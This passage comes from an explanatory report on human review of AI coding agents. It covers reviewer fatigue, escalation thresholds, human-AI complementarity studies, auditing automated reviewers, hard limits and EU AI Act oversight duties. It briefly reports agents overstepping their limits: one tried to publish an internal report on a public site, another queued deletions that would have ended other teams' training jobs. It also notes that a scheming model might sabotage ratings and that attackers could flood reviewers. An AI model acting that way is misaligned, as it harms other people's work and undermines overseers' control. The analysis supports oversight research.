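| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating less works only if the guard is reasonably good at choosing which cases to escalate. For C = 25, the formula's catch rates add up to about 61 over all 125 reviews and about 52 over the first 80, so the last 45 add only about 9. If the dangerous actions came evenly through the queue, sending the person 80 cases would catch more than sending all 125 only if at least 63 of the 80 were dangerous. A guard that chose its 80 at random would include about 53, and the person would catch fewer dangerous actions than by reviewing all 125.

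Turan says that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that nobody measured it in people. Any curve that falls steeply enough would produce a similar result. The curve also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the planted commands that came early in a session. All the results come from one small set of actions, so they support the general warning much better than any particular escalation rate.

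The escalation rule can also account for fatigue. Suppose one more review would tire a reviewer enough to lower their catch rate by 2 percentage points for the next 40 cases. If 0.1% of those cases are harmful and each harmful case causes a loss of 10,000, the expected harm across them is 400. The extra review then adds about 8 in missed harm, on top of 1 for the reviewer's time. For a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions, the minimum probability of harm that justifies a review rises from 0.011% to 0.1%. An attacker can exploit fatigue by overloading reviewers with harmless cases.

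### Disagreement about what is risky

A team also needs to know what its reviewers should be catching. Turan had three simulated reviewers, a language model playing cautious, pragmatic and strict-compliance roles, label the same 125 actions. A statistic called Fleiss' κ measures how much they agreed:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The simulated reviewers scored 0.52, which is usually considered moderate. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed with each other much more, scoring 0.71 on a similar measure for pairs.

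The three roles in the example were written to differ, and real reviewers might agree more or less often. Still, the example shows why adding people doesn't always let a team review more cases. If two reviewers have different tolerances for risk, some cases will need a third opinion, and an agent may get a different answer depending on who is on shift. A written policy on common cases, such as whether agents may install new packages, would save some of the time spent on these disagreements.

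The disagreement also affects the fatigue results, because Turan's own labels determine which actions count as "dangerous actions let through". The majority of the simulated reviewers matched those labels on 74% of the actions.

### Giving a person a workload budget

Turan's guard uses the same threshold throughout a session. FALCON, a method from Zhang and colleagues, lets the decision change as the person works. It counts the cases the person has handled and learns when to use their remaining attention.

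The fatigue curve has two parts, because people often improve as they settle into a task. With n as the number of cases handled so far, accuracy first rises from a starting level w₀ to a peak w_peak at case n₁:

w(n) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(n/n₁)².

It then falls towards a minimum, w_base:

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂))).

n₂ marks the middle of the decline, and k sets how steep it is. With one set of example values and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches 100% after 5 cases. It falls to about 85% by the 38th case the person handles and 73% by the 60th. Cases that the AI decides don't add to the count, and the person doesn't recover until the next session.

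A developer using FALCON sets upper and lower limits on the share of cases that the person handles. With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, the AI decides roughly 40% of cases alone. The lower limit stops FALCON from leaving the person out. During training, FALCON receives a penalty for going outside the limits, and the penalty grows until FALCON stays within them. Within the limits, it learns which cases to send to the person and when. It might leave an easy early case to the AI so that the person is less tired when a hard one comes later.

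FALCON was more accurate than the earlier methods Zhang and colleagues tested, at every level of human involvement and on all four of their image collections. However, the experts were simulated. The program drew each one's fatigue curve from a set range and made their errors at random, so a tired expert was as likely to get an easy image wrong as a hard one. The comparison also favours FALCON because it was designed around this kind of fatigue. The results show that accounting for fatigue helps when fatigue follows the assumed pattern, but nobody has yet established that it does in people who review agents.

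### Tracking accuracy that drifts

In practice, accuracy doesn't always fall smoothly. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, so their false-alarm rate rose from about 17% to 28%. Turan's formula covers only missed dangers, but a reviewer who declined this way would also block more harmless work.

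Mou and colleagues also studied people labelling simple images of animals and vehicles. Nine of them passed the attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second. A few easy test questions may therefore not show that a reviewer is becoming less accurate.

Their system learns how a person's accuracy changes over a session instead of assuming a fatigue curve. Where possible, it also checks whether the person's recent answers were right. On simulated experts modelled on three of the image labellers, it raised the combined accuracy of person and AI by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a system that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the labellers' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last could be due to chance. The replayed answers are better evidence than a purely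 simulated expert, but they cover only three people.

Most of the gain came from knowing how accuracy usually changes over a session. Hiding all feedback on the person's recent answers reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, though feedback was more useful when the person unexpectedly did badly for a while. A team could start by measuring how accuracy usually changes over a shift, and track individuals later if they often depart from that pattern.

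In agent review, tracking individual reviewers would probably require planted test cases. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could also use such records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only to decide which cases to send to reviewers.

Their system gives the AI more decisions as the person tires, which makes sense for labelling images if the AI is by then more accurate than the person. It could be dangerous for reviewing an agent's actions, because the cases that reach a person may be the ones an automated reviewer judges badly. When the reviewer is tired, it is safer to hold the action until a rested reviewer is available, or to block it.

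### Many agents per person

One person may be responsible for several agents at once. If each agent works for an average of 30 minutes, then stops for a review that takes an average of 5, the person can complete at most 12 reviews an hour. Each review lets an agent work for another 30 minutes on average, so the person can keep no more than 6 agents working on average.

Because a stopped agent sends no new requests, the queue can't grow without limit, but the agents spend more of their time waiting. With the same kinds of random variation as before, the averages are:

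| Agents | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 81% | 13 minutes | 4.9 |
| 14 | almost 100% | 40 minutes | 6.0 |

Doubling the number of agents adds only about one agent's worth of work. It also leaves the person with almost no break, and the fatigue models predict that judgement is worst under those conditions. The table leaves out the time the person needs to recall what each agent was doing when switching between them, so the limit may be lower.

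An automated reviewer raises the limit by asking the person less often. If 300 agents each took 100 actions an hour and asked the user at the rate in OpenAI's snapshot (3 times per 10,000 actions), one person would get only 9 requests an hour. The person could manage that queue but would oversee very little of the 30,000 actions the agents took each hour. At the rate in the earlier example, where auto mode let through 2 harmful actions in every 10,000, about 6 harmful actions an hour would run without the person seeing them. A person can therefore answer requests from many more agents than they can supervise.

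These calculations also treat the agents' requests as unrelated. Agents that run on the same model and use the same servers may all stop together when a password expires or a service fails, causing a surge of requests that takes hours to clear. Grouping identical requests would let a person answer them once, but a wrong answer would then apply to every agent.

Agents can also affect one another in ways that reviewers can't see from any single request. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that arise from interactions between agents, including oversight that becomes saturated before people can intervene. An organisation that runs all the agents can pause them while its reviewers catch up, but it has no authority to stop another organisation's agents, which may keep sending work.

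## Where human judgement adds something

When an automated reviewer has already checked an action, having a person check it again is only sometimes worthwhile. The person might catch something the automated reviewer missed, settle a question it couldn't decide, or have authority it lacks, such as the right to say what the task was. Anthropic's testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. The experiment didn't test whether people could help in the other two ways, because the projects weren't the testers' own and the planted commands were plainly dangerous.

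### Does combining people with AI help?

Most of the evidence on combining people with AI comes from outside agent review. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

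When people alone beat the AI, combining the two did better than people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone beat people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People classified bird photographs correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

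Catching dangerous commands looks more like the hotel-review task, since auto mode did far better than the testers. But in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. A coding agent can instead run a command only if both the person and the automated reviewer allow it. The person then can't undo a correct block, so adding human review can't lower detection, although it can add delays and wrong refusals. The meta-analysis is therefore mainly a reason not to let people overrule an automated reviewer that is better than they are.

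Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of these results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as an idea to test.

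*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) gives a more hopeful reading of the 2024 result. Its re-analysis of the same papers found that most experiments overlooked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether they were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback, but the evidence is tentative. People who review agents may rarely get such feedback, because they can't learn from a harmful action that nobody notices.

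### Tests on oversight tasks

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), proposes strengthening human oversight by giving people AI assistance and by dividing cases between people and AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both at the company in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked an AI model and paid raters whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The model decided the cases it was more than 62% confident about, and people decided the other 280. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%, so dividing the cases raised overall accuracy from the model's 87.7% to 89.3%. They chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly exaggerated.

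Two later projects found less benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used 3,957 safety questions, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an agent had behaved deceptively.

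| Task | AI alone | Several people voting | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts in AI answers | 87.7% | 80.6% | 1.6 points |
| Knowledge, long documents and deception | 68.9% | 49.9% | 0.4 points |
| Safety-related questions | 65.3% | 62.5% | −0.3 points |

The last figure is an average over 260 ways of setting up the combination, each using its best-performing rule for dividing the questions.

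Handing a case to a person can correct a mistake or introduce one:

change in accuracy = share of cases the person corrects − share of cases the person gets wrong after the AI got them right.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, people were right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 12.7% of questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Giving people every question would therefore have lowered accuracy by 2.8 points compared with using the model alone. A perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, but the researchers couldn't reliably tell when to use people's answers. The model's confidence was a poor guide. On unsafe robot tasks, the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer every time, which caused one method to miss 39 corrections that people could have made.

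Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and stronger models have since appeared. A better automated reviewer would leave fewer mistakes for people to correct, so these figures don't measure how much people would add to one.

The robot tasks show that people can catch dangers a model misses. On one group of unsafe tasks, people refused 48 that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. People were also more cautious in general, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused 1 that people accepted. People caught 20 unsafe tasks that Gemini 3 Flash missed and missed 8 that it caught. The two were about equally good on safe tasks, so caution doesn't explain people's advantage over Gemini.

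AI assistance can remove this advantage. On questions Sonnet got wrong, people who saw its three most likely answers were right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people working alone. Shi and colleagues can't confirm that they assigned people to the two groups at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Xu and colleagues similarly found that showing people two likely answers helped mainly when the AI's suggestions were correct.

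Jain and colleagues had more success when they showed raters the model's search results and quotations but hid its verdict, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice and were already more accurate without help. By then, showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. A developer who finds a display that helps new reviewers would need to test it again once those reviewers have experience.

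### Plans and commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents and only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that people are better at finding mistakes in them.

If 30% of plans contained a real fault, a reviewer who rejected every faulty plan and 13% of the sound ones would reject 39% overall. A reviewer who couldn't tell faulty plans from sound ones and rejected 39% of each would have the same overall rate. Planting known faults in plans, as Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands, would help distinguish between these two cases.

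Users probably reject many plans because they prefer something else, such as a smaller change or a different library. Rejecting a plan before the agent has started wastes little work, and it is useful even when the plan is technically sound, because the user may not want what it would produce. In the branch case, a user shown a plan to delete branches from the shared server could have said that they meant only their own copies. But a user who rejects plans based on preference won't necessarily notice one that exposes a password.

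*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) also suggests that people contribute more to planning than to execution. Anthropic had a model classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. They didn't need to be programmers to contribute. One example is an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a script must enforce and notices a case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

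Sessions with users rated as novices at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The classifier based its ratings partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that went well could therefore have made its user look more expert, which would exaggerate the link between expertise and success.

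Experiments on plan review give mixed results. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that involving users could help repair imperfect plans but didn't consistently improve results across tasks. Users tended to trust the agent, and their trust was poorly matched to its performance when the plan was bad. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary experiment, found signs that letting a model refine its plan raised people's trust without helping them judge the plan more accurately. Explanations improved people's judgements but barely changed their trust.

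An agent may also not follow a good plan, so a user who checks only the plan would miss a harmful command that isn't in it.

### What the user meant

Users are the best source on what they asked for, even if they are poor judges of shell commands. The user who wanted to "clean up old branches" could have made the scope clear by answering "only on my machine". An automated reviewer has to infer this from the request, and most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined happened because the reviewer misread what the user had consented to.

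A question about intent can therefore be a better use of the user's time than an approval prompt. The user knows the answer to "Should I delete these 14 branches from the team's server as well?", but if a prompt displays the deletion command, they first have to work out its effects.

An automated system can also block an action and leave a person to decide what to do next. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt without human help, then asked the user how to continue. The user might know whether to send the report to another internal drive or wait until the first one was working again.

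People may know facts that never appear in the agent's record. A folder that looks abandoned may hold the only copy of a customer's data, or a colleague may have asked in a meeting for a server to stay on. According to Anthropic's customer story, agents at the healthcare technology company Garner Health explore the material they can reach and pause for a person only when they need context they can't find. This works only if the agent detects that something is missing, which it may not do if a folder looks ordinary.

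Other people may not know what the user knows. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, people and models predicted which of two chatbot replies the original user had preferred. Three people voting were right 46.1% of the time on the held-out questions, and Sonnet was right 53.4%. In one example, the user had preferred a reply that ended with a question about a movie. Both models chose the other reply, and Sonnet explained that the question was out of place without earlier context. But the test had left out the earlier conversation, where the movie may have come up. A specialist in another office who is asked about a user's intent could lack context in the same way.

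The user's authority also has limits. They can authorise deleting their own branches, but shared ones may belong to colleagues. In another incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Even if the user had approved, the people running those jobs might not have. A developer needs to send such a request to whoever is responsible for the system, and a prompt on the user's screen may not be enough to do that.

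### Setting the rules

Some disagreements are about what an agent should be allowed to do, and better predictions of harm can't settle them. An engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people because he doesn't like the agent acting on his behalf when he communicates with people. Another manager could reasonably allow the same messages, and neither would be making a factual mistake that an automated reviewer could correct.

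Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary for questions like this because human values change and people are by definition the best judges of their own preferences. They doubt that AI systems could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. Their argument supports asking people what they want, but it doesn't show that a person should approve each action. The Garner manager stated the preference once, and the system can apply it thousands of times.

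Written rules also avoid the kind of disagreement that Turan found among simulated reviewers. But people write bad rules too, such as the overly broad shell-command approvals common among Claude Code users. An organisation therefore has to review its rules, including those in its agents' instruction files.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines how people and AI review such files. Something missing was the subject of 24.6% of people's comments, compared with 5.4% of the AI reviewers' comments. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI reviewers' comments and 2.8% of people's. People also questioned rules that were untrue, out of date or unnecessary. For example, a reviewer would have to know that a server had been retired to object to a perfectly formatted rule telling agents to deploy through it.

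The researchers then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and the full repository, and counted how many of the 1,912 concerns raised by people the AI reviewers also raised. The best one raised 3.9% of them, and all three together raised 6.9%. The researchers conclude that the task itself sets this limit, but their evidence doesn't establish that, since a different model or better information about the project might raise the figure. The test also counted only concerns that people had raised, so an AI reviewer got no credit for finding a valid problem that people had missed.

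*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite position on code. It argues that agents can serve every goal of code review at lower cost, and that people reading a diff are good at finding surface problems but unreliable at finding deep logical errors. The silent-defect experiment supports part of this argument, since people fixed only 39% of the defects. But the case for replacing human reviewers is stronger for errors that software can check than for decisions about what the software should do. Tests can reveal a wrong total in a billing program, but they can't establish whether a team still wants a rule.

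Even for code, people usefully filter AI suggestions. Zhong and colleagues sampled suggestions that open-source developers hadn't adopted and found that the most common reason was incorrect code, at 28.7% of the sample. Developers therefore caught some of the AI reviewers' mistakes, but the sample doesn't show how many they accepted.

### Auditing the automated reviewer

People can also check the automated reviewer by labelling a sample of the cases it has judged and comparing their labels with its verdicts. This takes far less time than approving every action, and the results can improve all later decisions. Jain and colleagues expect people to keep a similar role even if AI raters take over routine judging, because developers would still need human judgements to evaluate the raters.

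A second model could do the labelling faster, but it is more likely than a person to make the same mistakes as the first. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. An ideal choice between a person and a model would have been right 78.1% to 79.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for an ideal choice between the two models. A less accurate auditor can therefore be more useful if their mistakes are different. Jain and colleagues add that a model capable of scheming might sabotage its ratings, which is a reason not to rely entirely on models to check one another.

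When harm is rare, an audit can be badly wrong even if the auditors are good. In the earlier example, auto mode allowed roughly 9,950 actions, 2 of them harmful. Auditors who caught 90% of harmful actions and wrongly labelled 1% of harmless ones would probably find both harmful actions, but they would also label about 99 harmless ones as harmful. The audit would then count about 50 times as many harmful actions as auto mode had really allowed.

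If s is the share of actions labelled harmful, q the auditors' catch rate and f their false-alarm rate, the corrected estimate of the base rate is

b = (s − f) / (q − f).

This gives the correct figure of 0.02% when f is exactly 1%. If the developer believed f was 0.9%, the estimate would be 0.13%, more than six times the correct figure. It is safer to have someone investigate each of the roughly 101 actions labelled harmful to find out what it did and whether the user wanted it. This takes little work and corrects the false alarms, but it can't find the harmful actions that the auditors labelled harmless.

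In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each main stage of their automated review, which they call a sanity check. Even if the review made no mistakes on those 30 papers, its true error rate at that stage could plausibly be as high as 10%. A second agent, built on a different family of models, checked more papers, but the researchers warn that agreement between agents doesn't establish accuracy because different models can make similar errors.

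Like other reviewers, auditors should record their own judgement before they see the automated verdict. They also need more information than the command and the user's request. With only those, they will misjudge some of the same ambiguous requests as the classifier, and may have to ask the user what they meant.

### Rare, irreversible actions

Even with auto mode as the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Anthropic describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when a session can change live servers. He checks each action by hand, weighing the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

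The escalation rule supports this. Suppose a mistake would cost 1,000,000, a hundred times as much as in the earlier examples, and a careful review costs 20 instead of 1. If we ignore wrong refusals, even a person who catches only 13.6% of harmful actions is worth asking when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 6,800. Automatically blocking the action may not be a good alternative, because the company needs to update its live systems. If there are only a few such changes a day, reviewers also have time to inspect the likely effects.

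That calculation shows only that weak review is better than none. The same reviewer would still let through 86.4% of the harmful changes. Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous production changes its users catch, so its recommendation rests more on the size of the possible loss than on evidence that people review these changes well.

Hard technical limits work better than user approval where the user lacks the expertise to judge an action. This is why Anthropic relies on a fixed boundary in Claude Cowork. For example, Cowork can give an agent access to a folder while preventing it from deleting anything there, even if the user is tired, confused or deceived.

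A limit can also take effect before a person has the chance to act. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In one case, opening a project was enough to run an attacker's command, because Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Even a careful reviewer couldn't have refused in time. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings.

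Strict limits have drawbacks. A ban on deletion blocks the deletions a user wants as well as the harmful ones. Cowork's isolation also kept out the security software that companies use to watch their employees' computers. Administrators can export records of what happened, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Developers can use hard limits for some people and actions, and human review for others. An office worker's agent could be blocked from deleting shared files, while an administrator who understands the system reviews the occasional request for an exception. Developers can also make some actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. That gives someone time to notice a mistake, and may prevent more harm than asking a user to predict the mistake from a command.

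### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, whatever the measured benefit of a particular reviewer. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, says that people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must supply it in a way that enables the people assigned to oversight, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

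- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face matched at a distance, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

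These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues. Many coding agents probably fall outside these categories, but an agent that ranks job applicants could be covered.

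Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider might try to comply with a stop button and a warning about automation bias, although Mackworth's experiments give little reason to think that urging people to be attentive would work. But the article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so a regulator has grounds to ask for more. If reviewers approved most of the errors planted in a test, the provider would struggle to argue that the oversight was effective.

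### Responsibility without control

A person can be formally responsible for an agent without really being able to control it. Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace and defence industry, argues in Security Management's *The Authority Gap* that people can't audit reasoning at machine speed, so they end up approving decisions without properly checking them. This slows the work and creates a false sense of security. The reviewer may also take the blame when something goes wrong, because their approval was logged.

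The law may not prevent this. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that if a system causes harm, it will matter how far the person overseeing it followed the provider's instructions. A company could point to instructions telling its reviewer to check every action carefully, even if it had given that reviewer several hundred actions an hour.

One argument for holding a named person responsible is that it gives an organisation someone who can answer questions and a reason to take care. The Gusto engineer accepts this, saying, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is reasonable in his case because he understands the systems, chooses when to leave auto mode and can refuse an action. It would be much less fair to hold an office worker responsible for clicking "allow" on a command they couldn't read. Blaming that worker also does little to prevent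 the next accident, because they can't change the prompt, the workload or the agent's permissions.

Tidwell proposes that people audit the rules governing agents rather than their individual actions, and that a supervisor confirm unusual requests. This gives people more time to exercise judgement, but managers can rubber-stamp a policy as easily as a command, so someone still has to test whether the rules work.

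Article 14 partly answers this by making providers responsible for designing systems that people can oversee. If a reviewer couldn't understand an action or stop it in time, that is evidence of a fault in the design. An organisation can apply the same principle internally by recording how many cases each reviewer had, what information they saw and whether they had the power to refuse. After an accident, those records would help show whether the reviewer was careless or the organisation had given them a job nobody could do well.
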